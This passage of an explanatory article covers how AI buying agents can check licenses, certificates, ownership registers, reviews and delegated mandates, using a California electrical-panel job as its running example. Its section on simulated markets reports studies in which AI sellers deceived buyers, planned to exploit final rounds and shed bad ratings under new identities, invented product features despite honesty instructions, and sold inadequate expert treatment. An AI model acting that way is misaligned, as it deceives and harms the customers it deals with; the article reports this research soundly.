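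A companion regulation will apply across the EU from July 10, 2027. It replaces national rules on how to identify beneficial owners with a single set, and lowers the general threshold from more than 25% to 25% or more. The European Commission will be able to set a lower threshold, normally 15% or less, for kinds of company that pose a higher risk. If the cable company were one of those kinds, a 15% threshold would bring its three 20% shareholders into the register.

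### The privacy case against open registers

The owners who brought the EU case argued that publication exposed them and their families to fraud, kidnapping and blackmail. The court accepted that unlimited access was a serious intrusion into private life. Once anyone can download a person's name, birth month and business interests, nobody can control how others combine and reuse the information. AI has strengthened this objection, because an agent that can check one seller's owner in a second can also compile a list of every wealthy owner in a town. Public business records also help impostors, as the freight thieves showed.

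Supporters of open registers reply that a company gives its owners a legal privilege. If the company fails, its creditors normally can't take the owners' homes, so people who deal with it have a fair claim to know who owns and controls it. Outsiders also find things that officials miss. In 2021, reporters from *Le Monde*, OCCRP and other outlets used Luxembourg's register, then open to the public, to trace the people behind thousands of companies. A register can also stay open while hiding the details of owners who face a real threat, as Britain's does.

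The reply is persuasive for a company that sells $80,000 of cable, but less so for a self-employed electrician who works from home. Much of the conflict, though, comes from publishing names when the person asking needs only a yes or no. The wholesaler's agent has to know whether sanctioned people own half the company, and a register could answer that without naming the shareholders, much as a digital wallet can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing their birthday. The register would need every shareholding, including the small ones that a register starting at 25% leaves out.

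## Whether a genuine credential covers the job in hand

A company can have honest owners and a valid license and still not be allowed to do the work it is bidding for. The low voltage bidder may be in that position. Its C-7 license is genuine and current, the state had the authority to issue it, and the name on it matches the bid, but the homeowner's agent doesn't yet know whether it covers the job.

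### A test for coverage

An agent can compare a credential's scope with a job element by element: the acts, the place, the people who do the work, the dates, and any conditions, such as a price cap or a supervisor on site. Write the job as J = (a, l, w, t, c) and the credential as K = (A, L, W, T, C), where the capital letters stand for everything the credential allows. K covers J only if all five of these hold:

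- a ⊆ A: the credential allows every act that the job involves.
- l ∈ L: the job is in a place where the credential applies.
- w ⊆ W: the credential extends to everyone who will do the work.
- t ⊆ T: the whole job falls within the period when the credential is in force.
- c satisfies C: the job meets every condition attached to the credential.

The fourth line catches a license that is valid when the agent looks it up but expires on August 31, partway through a job that runs from August 28 to September 4.

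If any of the five elements fails, the credential doesn't cover the job. An agent that judges credentials by how closely they resemble the job will get this wrong, because a license that fits on four elements looks very like the right one but still doesn't permit the work. If no element has failed but at least one is unknown, such as who will do the work, the answer is "unknown" and the agent has to ask.

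The test is separate from authenticity. A forged electrical license would pass it, since the forger can write in any scope, and the genuine C-7 license may fail it. W3C cautions that a credential can be verifiable without being true. A credential can also be both verifiable and true but cover a different kind of work. The test does not measure quality either, so an electrician who leaves every connection loose still passes if the license covers the job.

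### The panel, solved

California's Contractors State License Board (CSLB) issues licenses in 42 specialty classes and a few general ones. CSLB's *Description of Classifications* limits a C-7 contractor to communication and low voltage systems that are "energy limited and do not exceed 91 volts", such as telephones, security cameras and garden lighting. An American house normally receives all its power through the electrical panel at 120 and 240 volts, so a genuine C-7 license does not cover work on the panel.

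| Element | The homeowner's job | The C-7 license | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Replace a 240-volt panel | Energy-limited systems of up to 91 volts | No |
| Place | California | California | Yes |
| Who does it | The bidder's own crew | The bidder | Yes |
| Dates | One day next month | In force until next year | Yes |
| Conditions | Bond required | Bond on file | Yes |

The license doesn't cover the job, but a C-10 (electrical) license would. *Section 832.10* of the California Code of Regulations allows C-10 holders to install or connect any electrical apparatus that transmits, transforms or uses electrical energy "in any form or for any purpose".

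The board's record would correctly describe the bidder's license as "current and active", because the contractor may still install doorbells and network cables. In one CSLB record, the line after the status reads "All information below should be reviewed", and the license class appears below that line. A C-7 contractor who took the panel job would risk their license, because the California Business and Professions Code's *Section 7117.6* (2021) makes working in a class the contractor doesn't hold a cause for disciplinary action.

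Before rejecting the bid, the agent should check whether the bidder also holds a C-10. Contractors can add any class they qualify for, and the bidder may have sent the wrong page. If the bidder has only the C-7, the agent should turn it down for the panel but could still hire it to run cable to the home office.

Bids from general contractors are harder to judge because the scope of their licenses depends on the rest of the contract. A class B general building contractor may take on a project with at least two unrelated trades besides framing and carpentry, such as a kitchen remodel that includes plumbing, tiling and a new panel. To contract for the panel alone, it needs its own C-10 license or a subcontractor who has one. A class B-2 residential remodeling contractor needs at least three unrelated trades in the contract. It may replace outlets and switches, but it needs the right license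 class or a suitably licensed subcontractor to replace an electrical system or its component parts, which almost certainly include a panel.

So a firm's license can cover work on a house under one contract but not the same work under another. An agent could accidentally cause this by splitting a kitchen remodel into separate contracts to get a better price on each. The class B contractor who could lawfully have done the whole remodel might then not be allowed to do the panel.

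General engineering contractors (class A), who build things like roads and dams, are in a similar position. CSLB's *Building Official Information Guide* says that a contractor who may pour concrete and put up fences for a freeway may also take a contract for the fence alone, if the fence is part of a class A project. This presumably excludes a fence around a home garden.

### Near misses

The other elements of the test can fail just as quietly.

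Suppose an experienced electrician from Reno bids on the panel job in California with a Nevada electrical license. The license covers this type of work, but only in Nevada, so it doesn't cover the job. The same class code can also mean different trades in the two states. California's code for electrical contracting is C-10, which means landscaping in Nevada. Nevada's electrical code is C-2, which means insulation and acoustical work in California. An agent that looked for "C-10" without recording which state had issued the license could send a landscaper to work on a live panel.

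Suppose the bidder has a California C-10 license, but the worker it plans to send has no license. This may be lawful, because the contractor's license belongs to the firm. Shouse Law Group, a California criminal defence firm, lists being an employee among the defences to a charge of unlicensed contracting. But California certifies individual electricians separately. For the general certificate, the Department of Industrial Relations accepts either an approved apprenticeship or 8,000 hours of work for a C-10 contractor. According to the commercial site Cinderblock, which cites the department, people doing electrical work for a C-10 firm must generally be certified electricians, registered apprentices, or registered trainees under supervision. The agent should therefore ask for the worker's certification rather than a contractor's license, which an employee doesn't need.

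The answer changes if the worker is the owner's cousin, who runs an unlicensed business and is borrowing the license for the day. A contractor who works under any name except the one on the license can be disciplined under the California Business and Professions Code's *Section 7117* (2020). Asking who employs the worker and who will send the invoice helps the agent tell these cases apart.

A trainee's registration allows them to do electrical work, including work on panels, only under the required supervision. A trainee who bids for the job alone can still truthfully say they are registered with the state to do electrical work, so the agent has to find out who will supervise and whether that person will be in the house.

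A lapsed bond can affect the period when a license is valid. California contractors must keep a bond in place, and the board can suspend a license when the bond lapses. SiteVetter's copy of the board's data marks this as "Contr Bond Susp" and has another status for lapsed workers' compensation insurance. A suspended license still lists the right class, so an agent that checked only the class would accept it.

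### Registered, certified and incorporated

Some credentials don't authorize the holder to do a job, but buyers assume they do. Issuers have often tried to correct this mistake.

A clinic's agent looking for infusion pumps will find sellers who advertise them as "FDA registered", sometimes with a certificate and a government logo. Companies that make or distribute medical devices for the American market generally have to register each year with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA says registration "does not denote approval, clearance, or authorization" of the company or its devices. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) treats any suggestion of official approval based on a registration number as misbranding, which is illegal.

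The certificates are misleading as well as irrelevant, because private firms make them and the FDA doesn't issue any for device registration. The FDA has asked these firms to stop, and its staff in China report that the certificates sometimes turn up in import paperwork. An agent that checked the registration number with the FDA might find a genuine entry, but the entry wouldn't show that anyone had approved the pump. To find that out, the agent has to search the FDA's databases of approved and cleared devices by product name.

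A device missing from those databases may still be legal. Many simple devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before they go on sale, so a buyer should expect the manufacturer to be registered but have no approval to show.

An ISO 9001 certificate means that an independent certifier has audited how a company manages quality. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the standard but doesn't certify anyone. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and IAF, an association of accreditation bodies, explains that the standard sets requirements for a company's management system, "not for its products". A certificate should give some confidence that the company can consistently deliver what its customers and the law require. It doesn't imply that any product is superior or has been certified against a standard, though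 it is sometimes misread that way.

Even as evidence about management, the certificate applies only to a defined scope. ISO (2003) told companies to be precise about which activities and locations their certificates cover, and not to put certification marks on products or packaging. The trading company that offered to sell $80,000 of copper cable might have an ISO 9001 certificate for "sales and distribution of electrical goods" at its head office. The cable and the factory that draws the copper would be outside that scope. The wholesaler's agent needs evidence that a testing laboratory has certified this type of cable for use in buildings.

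In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 makes a certificate of incorporation conclusive evidence that a company is duly registered. The certificate states the company's name, number, date of incorporation and type, but it does not authorize the company to do regulated work. A new company that wants to take deposits from the public still needs permission from the financial regulators, and a newly incorporated electrical firm in California still needs a contractor's license in its own name.

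| Document | What the issuer attests | What buyers often infer | What to look up instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA establishment registration | A company has registered a site and listed its devices | The FDA approved the device | The device, in the FDA's databases |
| ISO 9001 certificate | A management system meets the standard, within a scope | The product meets a standard | The product's own certification |
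| Certificate of incorporation | A company exists | The company may trade in its field | The regulator's license for that field |

### Why software finds scope hard to read

Software can compare an expiry date with today's date because both have a standard format, but a credential's scope is usually a paragraph of prose written for contractors and building inspectors.

An agent can't reduce the C-7 definition to a rule that accepts anything up to 91 volts, because CSLB's *C-7* page excludes low voltage fire alarms. Class C-16, fire protection, leaves out electrical alarm systems, and class C-28, which covers locks, motion detectors and other security equipment, excludes fire alarms too. An agent that matched a fire alarm job to the names of the classes might try all three before reaching the right one, C-10, the electrical class. The C-10 definition never mentions alarms, but a draft information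 sheet that the City of San Francisco (2023) wrote for its own staff lists fire alarms among the systems that electrical contractors install.

A language model can read these paragraphs, which ordinary software can't, but it still has to interpret lists that are "not limited to" their examples and terms that depend on other rules. For example, the law that created class B-2 lets license holders make "minor alterations" to electrical systems, and the board may define that term later.

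Every state also has its own classes, so a developer who has worked out California's has to start again for Arizona. The standard format for signed credentials doesn't help much, because it has no field for scope. An issuer that wants to include scope must put it among the claims about the subject, under a name it chooses. One board might sign "classification: C-10" and another "trade: electrical, residential only", and software written to read the first couldn't interpret the second.

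### Machine-readable scope

The most developed attempt to fix this comes from international trade. UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body for trade facilitation and electronic business, is writing a set of specifications called the UN Transparency Protocol, mainly so that buyers can check sustainability claims along a supply chain. It includes the digital conformity credential, a signed file in the W3C format that serves as a product certificate.

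UN/CEFACT's *Conformity Credential*, an older version of the specification, includes a worked example in which a certifier has assessed an electric-car battery. An agent buying that battery would check the scope as follows.

1. Which product? The file identifies a 300 Ah battery by its product number and serial number, which the agent compares with the one in the seller's offer. A separate field records whether the certifier confirmed the battery's identity or took the manufacturer's word for it.

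2. Which rules? The file names an industry rulebook on greenhouse gases, and within it a single criterion, the emissions from making the battery. The agent now knows that the certificate has no bearing on whether the battery catches fire.

3. What result? The file gives the threshold, the declared value and a true-or-false field for whether the battery conforms.

This is much better than a PDF with a logo, but the example still relies on prose for its full unit. Its numeric fields give the emissions as 10 kilograms, and only the written description of the criterion shows that this is per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity. Software that read only the numeric fields would mistake the footprint of one kilowatt-hour of capacity for that of the whole battery.

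In that version, the "scope" field contained only the name of the certification scheme. Version 0.7.0 is more exact because UN/CEFACT's *Core Vocabulary* divides a scheme into profiles, each with its own criteria, and defines a profile as "the precise scope of a conformity attestation". Schemes and profiles can also have standard codes for countries and industries.

A certifier can leave much of this out, however. UN/CEFACT's published schema, the file that software uses to check whether a credential has the right form, requires the scheme but not the profile. Within each assessment, the fields for the product and the true-or-false result are also optional, although under the written requirements any credential UN/CEFACT accepts must identify what the certifier assessed. Special conditions, such as a limit to one country or one material, go into a free-text list. A credential could therefore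 pass the software's check with its scope missing or stated only in free text. An agent should treat those missing fields as unknown, not as a sign that the certificate has no limits.

The agent has to follow a link to the scheme owner's catalogue to find out what a scheme or profile covers. A central register of those catalogues is planned, but it isn't operating yet, according to the UN/CEFACT documentation for one implementation.

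The protocol is also late. The older version gave June 2025 as the date for a stable release, but NATA's *Announcement* (2026) reports that public comment opened only in May 2026. NATA is the Australian accreditation body, and its Brett Hyland leads the work on conformity credentials. The comment period has closed, but version 1.0 has not been released, and the specification is for pilot projects only.

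The credential won't help the homeowner much in any case, because it can describe a product, a facility or an organisation but not an individual electrician. The minutes in UN/CEFACT's *Conformity Group* record a decision in August 2026 that persons are out of scope. One participant, who works in the certification of people, argued for wording that would let them back into scope later. The schema's list of attestation types includes certification and calibration but not licenses. A licensing board could borrow the design, with its separate fields for subject, rules and result, but it would have to write its own version.

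The *Eclipse Conformity Assessment Policy and Credential Profile*, a project at the open-source software host Eclipse Foundation, is meant to let a buyer write a requirement as a policy that software can test against signed credentials. It would also treat a credential that a party issued to itself as only a declaration, whatever its title. With something like this, a homeowner's agent could specify "a C-10 license from California, in force on June 10" before any bids came in.

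Certificates on paper and in PDF will still be used for the foreseeable future, according to an earlier UN standard, from July 2024, described in NATA's *United Nations publishes first standard on product conformity data*. Agents will therefore have to keep extracting scope from prose.

### Lawful providers that a strict match rejects

A contractor might fairly object that the coverage test is too strict. The law has many exceptions, so an agent that demands a license matching every part of a job will turn away people who are entitled to do it.

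In California, for example, since January 2025 someone without a license may do a job worth less than $1,000 in total if it needs no building permit and they employ nobody to help. A retired painter can legally offer to paint a bedroom for $600, but an agent that insisted on a class C-33 painting license would refuse them.

The state also lets specialty contractors do work from other trades when it is incidental to their own. A heating and air-conditioning contractor with a C-20 license can wire the air conditioner it installs. An agent that required separate licenses for the cooling and electrical work would reject nearly every air-conditioning firm in California.

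Reciprocity is more confusing because it means different things in different professions. For contractors, it usually makes a second license easier to get. According to *California Department of Consumer Affairs*, a copy of the board's instructions from the licensing consultancy Labyrinth, the board may excuse an applicant who meets the reciprocity requirements from the trade examination. The electrician from Reno would still have to apply, and can't take the panel job until the board issues a license. For nurses, reciprocity can be permission to work. Most US states belong to a compact that lets a nurse with a multistate license from one member state work in all the others. A hospital's agent that rejected every nurse with an out-of-state license would lose good candidates in Arizona, which is a member, but would usually be right in California, which isn't.

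These cases are a good argument against comparing the credential with a description of the job, but a much weaker one against the coverage test itself, because the test only has to run on the credentials that the job requires. The provider passes if, for each permission the law requires, a valid credential covers the job. The law requires no permission to paint the $600 bedroom, so the painter passes without a license.

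| Job in California | What the law requires | What a crude match would do |
|---|---|---|
| Paint a bedroom for $600, alone, no permit | No license | Refuse an unlicensed painter |
| Install an air conditioner and connect it | C-20 | Refuse for lack of a C-10 |
| Remodel a kitchen, including plumbing, tiling and a panel | B, or separate licensed trades | Refuse the class B firm for lack of a C-10 |
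| Replace a panel, nothing else | C-10, or class B with a C-10 subcontractor | Perhaps accept a C-7 for "electrical systems" |

The last row is a false acceptance and the rest are false refusals. All of them happened because the agent began with the bidder's credential and asked whether it seemed to fit. As with the mask certificates, the agent should start from the law and work out R(J) before it opens any bid.

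1. The agent describes the job from the homeowner's instructions alone: replace a 240-volt panel in a house in California, on a given date, for about $3,200.

2. It looks up what the law requires for that job, from the licensing board and the local building department, and saves the answer with its source. Replacing a panel needs a permit and costs more than $1,000, so the small-job exemption fails twice over.

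3. It opens the bids, extracts the class, state, holder and dates from each license, and runs the coverage test.

4. If a bidder relies on an exception, the agent checks the conditions of that exception against its own description of the job. Shouse Law Group lists "small operation" work as another defence to unlicensed contracting, a misdemeanor that can bring six months in jail, so unlicensed bidders have every reason to claim that a job is small.

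Writing down the required license before opening the bid matters most when the reader is a language model, because language models are suggestible. An agent that has already written down "C-10" can compare it with the bidder's "C-7" and see that they differ. An agent that opens the bid first reads "state-licensed, electrical systems" and may then look for a reason to accept the license.

Working out R(J) is harder than comparing two codes, and an agent that gets it wrong will misjudge every bidder in the same way. But the requirement doesn't depend on who is bidding, so a developer could have someone who knows the trade check the answer once for panel replacements in California, and thousands of homeowners' agents could use it until the law changes.

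## What holding a credential says about quality

Suppose three bidders for the panel job all hold the C-10 license that California requires. Each may lawfully do the work, but the license can't help the homeowner's agent predict which of them will do it well, because all three have one. Even when only some bidders hold a credential, it is evidence of quality only if good providers are more likely to hold it than bad ones.

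### Lemons and signals

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how buyers who can't judge quality may end up with only bad sellers to choose from, a problem economists call adverse selection. His example was used cars, but something similar could happen with electricians. Suppose half of them do careful work, which costs them $3,000 per panel, and half do careless work, which costs them $2,000. Homeowners would pay $3,600 for careful work and $2,200 for careless work, but they can't tell which they will get, so they offer the average, $2,900. The careful electricians would lose money at that price, so they stop bidding. Once homeowners realise only careless electricians are left, the price falls to $2,200.

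Michael Spence described a solution in 1973. Careful electricians can signal their quality by doing something that careless ones would not find worth copying. A hard exam works if careless electricians would have to spend more to pass it than they would gain from charging higher prices. A $50 badge that anyone can buy doesn't distinguish the two groups, because both will buy it.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies these ideas to AI agents that hire other agents. An agent that summarises contracts well and one that does it badly can publish identical descriptions of their skills. Mittal argues that providers do better by advertising honestly when keeping up an exaggerated claim through tests and repeated dealings would cost them more than they gain by overclaiming once. A buyer can raise that cost by giving the agent a task whose answer the buyer already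 knows. The buyer has to repeat the test from time to time, because a provider can replace the underlying model without changing the advertisement.

### The arithmetic of a badge

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a provider with a badge is good:

P(good | badge) = P(badge | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(badge | good) × P(good) + P(badge | bad) × P(bad)]

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 electricians are good, and that 60% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones have a certain credential. Then 540 good electricians and 50 bad ones have it, so the chance that an electrician with the credential is good is 540/590, or 91.5%. Checking for the credential raises the agent's estimate by only 1.5 percentage points, from 90%.

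If 80% of the bad electricians have the badge, the chance falls to 540/620, or 87.1%. The table changes only how many bad providers have the badge.

| Bad providers with the badge | Chance of a good provider, with badge | Chance of a good provider, without badge |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98.9% | 79.3% |
| 50% | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| 60% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 87.1% | 94.7% |

In the last row, the agent should prefer an electrician without the badge. A careful firm with twenty years of referrals might not bother to get a badge, while a bad firm might need one to find customers.

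An agent will rarely know these percentages, but it can at least find out what an applicant must do to get the badge and whether the issuer ever revokes it.

### Trust seals on websites

One well-known badge really was more common among bad providers. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from an organisation called TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites and tested them for spam, spyware and scams. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

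Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and in a comparison limited to sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

TRUSTe's seal was easy to get, because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments of their practices, and the applicants paid its fees. The seal was also hard to lose. TRUSTe reported only two revocations in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

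TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal. Even if both statements are true, they don't help TRUSTe's case much, because the sites that applied may have been far worse than average before certification. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe never prohibited. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. The seal may therefore have accurately shown that a site met TRUSTe's narrow standard, but visitors who took it as a general sign of safety were still worse off.

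BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among the 287 that held its privacy seal, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and pass a more detailed review. But the process was slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

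A seal can also become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. This is lower than 5.4% because it covers all members, not only the popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and applied current ones to past members, so the trend is approximate. It fits the idea that reputable early members such as Microsoft gave the seal a good name that later members benefited from.

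AI shoppers appear to give badges some weight by default. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose products in a mock online shop that assigned an "Overall Pick" tag at random. All three favoured products with the tag. Nothing available to the models showed that the tag was meaningless, and newer models may behave differently. But a seller who can get a similar tag cheaply has a good reason to do so.

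### Licenses for home services

Researchers have had difficulty showing that licenses are better evidence of quality than TRUSTe's seal was, even though licenses are harder to get.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American platform where homeowners ask tradespeople for quotes. Professionals could upload a license, and the platform displayed a badge after verifying it, typically about six days later. The length of the delay was effectively random, so the researchers could compare bids from just before and just after the badge appeared.

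The badge had no detectable effect on a professional's chance of being hired. A first review raised that chance by 2.8 percentage points, a large increase given that only 7% of bids led to a recorded hire. In a separate survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements, fewer than 1% mentioned licensing among their top three reasons for choosing that person, and 37% were unsure whether the job legally required a license.

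These results describe what homeowners care about, and homeowners could be wrong. To study quality, Farronato and colleagues scored how strict each state's licensing rules were for 18 occupations, based on fees, exams, training and experience. Where rules were one standard deviation stricter, homeowners received 2.2% fewer quotes and paid 3.2% more. They were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the platform again. The journal version, *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), reaches the same conclusions and adds some evidence that buyers treat licenses and reviews as substitutes.

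Most earlier studies found similar results. Farronato and colleagues cite studies of electricians, contractors, dentists, accountants and physicians in which stricter licensing either did not affect quality or lowered it. One possible reason is that higher prices lead some people to do the work themselves or go without. The clearest exception they cite is teaching, where stricter requirements brought some improvement, mainly in high-income areas. Other studies suggest that licenses help minority and immigrant workers show their quality to customers who might otherwise underrate them.

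The study compared places with strict licensing rules to places with looser ones, most of which still required a license. It didn't test whether license holders do better work than people without a license, so the homeowner's agent shouldn't conclude from it that an unlicensed electrician is as good as a licensed one.

The measure of quality is also weak for dangerous work. A homeowner may leave five stars the same evening because the new panel works and the electrician cleaned up, but a loose connection might not overheat for three years. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings probably miss long-term safety problems and harm to other people, and that their data may not reveal very rare but serious mistakes. Preventing such mistakes is a large part of the case for licensing electricians.

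### Reviews and track records

Reviews have an advantage over licenses because they describe work the provider has done. Supporters of deregulation argue that a good review system could replace much of licensing, since customers would quickly find out who does bad work.

Most providers have too few reviews to reveal rare failures. The median bid on the platform came from someone with four reviews and an average of 4.9 stars. An electrician who botches one job in ten has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of completing four jobs without a mistake. When an agent ranks a 4.9 above a 4.8 on so few reviews, the difference is mostly luck.

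Reviewers also do unpaid work for strangers. Arbel's *Reputation Failure* argues that reputation can fail because reviews are a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute to it. Dammann's *Electronic Word of Mouth and Consumer Protection* likewise rejects the view that reviews can adequately replace legal protections. An agent could help by writing an honest review after every job, which few people do.

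Fake reviews are a bigger problem where accounts cost almost nothing. ERC-8004 is a set of public blockchain registers where anyone can list an AI agent and rate other people's. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all the ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until May 13. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

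| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flags are partly guesswork. *AgentValve* (2026), which cites the same figures, explains that the flags come from tracing which account first funded each reviewer, and calls the groups only "candidate" campaigns. But it also reports that over 98% of the ratings include no declared proof of payment and no link to a task. A single top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent above 90 out of 100. A homeowner's agent should therefore give much more weight to reviews from a platform that confirms the reviewer paid for the job.

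### Reputation in simulated markets

Several teams have built artificial markets to test whether ratings keep AI sellers honest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A bad one cost $2 and sold for $3, but a seller could advertise it as good and charge $8. A seller therefore made $6 per sale by lying, compared with $4 by selling a good product honestly.

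With only ratings to restrain them, sellers made an average of 45.8 deceptive sales per run, out of 357. When questioned during the game, every seller said it planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit, which a buyer could win by paying $1 to challenge a false claim. If buyers challenge a lie with probability p, a liar expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars. When p is above 1/4, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns. The deposit is a signal of the kind Spence described, since it costs an honest seller nothing in the end but can cost a liar $8. Deceptive sales fell to 14.0 out of about 462.

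This was a hard test for ratings, though, because buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. Each version was run only five times, and the number of deceptive sales varied widely between runs. When the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, the deposits made little difference.

Ratings can work better when they affect sales. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that AI sellers under competitive pressure invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even with instructions to be honest. The simulated platform couldn't check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a seller's reputation by

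c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the seller's complaint rate, r is its current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The platform ignores complaints up to τ, about 7.5%, because even honest sellers get some. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero for the same excess complaints. The reason is that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each complaint probably represents more deceived customers.

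The sellers then lied much less, but only with prompting. Whenever a seller's rating fell, the software added a short note suggesting that the seller reconsider what might have lost it sales.

Expert services are even harder to judge, because the customer may never learn what was necessary. A homeowner told to replace a whole electrical panel can't easily tell whether a new breaker would have been enough. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 playing both experts and customers for 16 rounds. When customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, the default experts sold inadequate treatment for 87% of serious problems, compared with nearly 100% when customers couldn't. Experts instructed to maximise their own earnings sold inadequate treatment for every serious problem, whether or not customers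 could recognise them. Customers chose mainly by price and often returned to experts who had cheated them.

### What a license provides besides a prediction

Defenders of licensing can accept all this evidence and still prefer the licensed electrician, because if the work goes wrong, the homeowner can claim on the contractor's bond and complain to the licensing board.

Suppose a licensed and an unlicensed electrician each have a 5% chance of causing $8,000 of damage. If a homeowner could expect to recover half the loss from the licensed one and nothing from the other, the license would be worth 5% × $4,000 = $200 to the homeowner, even though the quality of the work is the same.

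Edelman notes that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, and that BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. A visitor who trusted a bad site because of its TRUSTe seal had no claim against TRUSTe.

Erlei and Meub's simulation somewhat supports the case for legal recourse. In single-round markets with no rules, customers refused to hire either the default experts or the selfish ones. When experts had a legal duty to fix the problem, every customer hired one and inadequate treatment disappeared, although many experts still overcharged. But the software enforced this duty by removing the option to break it, whereas a real homeowner has to notice the fault, prove who caused it and pursue the claim.

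An agent can also check the limits of this protection. A $25,000 bond won't cover the cost of rebuilding a house after a fire, and other customers may have claims on the same bond. The agent should find out how much liability insurance the firm has, because the license alone doesn't establish that.

Licensing may also make reviews more useful because it makes a bad record harder to escape. In Lei and colleagues' market, sellers showed in 63% of the researchers' probes that they intended to abandon a bad rating and return under a new identity. An electrician can open a new review-site profile in an evening, but needs the licensing board's approval to get a new license.

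## Whether the agent on the other side may bind anyone

The homeowner's agent writes to one of the three C-10 firms about the panel and gets an answer in four seconds, because a program handles the firm's bids. Even if the firm's license and reviews are in order, the homeowner still needs to know whether an offer from the program to do the job for $3,200 on June 10 would bind the firm.

### Three facts about the other agent

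The homeowner's agent has to find out which software it is dealing with, whom that software acts for, and what the software may agree to. Proposals for proving these facts are called "know your agent" (KYA), after the KYB checks that banks run on businesses.

An agent can show which software it is with an identifier that leads to its public key. It signs its messages so that a counterparty can recognise it later. The agent acts for a principal, the person or company that will owe the work or the money. The limits of the agent's authority come from a mandate, a signed record of what the principal has authorised it to do.

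Proving one of these facts does not prove the other two. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, points out that a key built into a device can show which agent is running there, but not that the agent acts for a licensed importer in Rotterdam. Kech runs GLEIF, which oversees the LEI. A chat program on the importer's own website clearly belongs to the importer, but it may be authorized only to answer questions about delivery times. A genuine mandate to sell $10,000 of goods proves little when a stranger attaches it to an email, since the stranger may not be the agent it names.

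Of the three, the software is the hardest to identify. Arbel and colleagues describe agents that consist of many copies of several models, some of which disappear within minutes. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI actor with stable goals from another. A homeowner mostly needs the thin kind, because only the electrician can be made to pay for a missed appointment. In its September 2026 working paper, *Agentic AI in Payments*, GLEIF similarly suggests concentrating for now on who controls an agent and what it may do, because agreeing on a universal identifier for agents may take years.

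### A chain of mandates, link by link

Authority often passes through several parties. Suppose a manufacturer of circuit breakers signs a mandate authorising its sales agent to accept orders of up to $10,000 until December 31. The sales agent passes some customers to a second program, a sub-agent, and signs a mandate letting the sub-agent accept orders of up to $15,000 until January 31. On December 15 the sub-agent offers the electrical wholesaler's agent a pallet of breakers for $15,000 and presents both mandates.

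The wholesaler's agent should check them from the top down.

1. It identifies the manufacturer by its number in a business register, and gets the company's key from a source other than the offer.

2. It checks that the officer who signed for the company had the power to do so.

3. It checks the officer's signature on the sales agent's mandate, and looks for permission to delegate. Without that permission, the chain ends here.

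4. It checks the sales agent's signature on the sub-agent's mandate. The key that made this signature must be the one the officer's mandate names, or anyone could attach a mandate of their own to the manufacturer's.

5. It sends the sub-agent a fresh random number to sign, which shows that the sub-agent controls the key in its mandate. It also checks that nobody has withdrawn either mandate.

6. It works out what the chain as a whole allows and compares that with the offer.

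For the last step, let S₁ be the set of deals that the first mandate allows, S₂ the set that the second allows, and so on. The authority of the agent at the end of the chain is

A = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

A deal must fall within the limits of every link in the chain of delegation, because nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. The lowest spending cap and the earliest end date in the chain therefore apply.

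| Link | Who signs | Maximum order | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to sales agent | A company officer | $10,000 | December 31 |
| Sales agent to sub-agent | The sales agent | $15,000 | January 31 |
| The whole chain | | $10,000 | December 31 |

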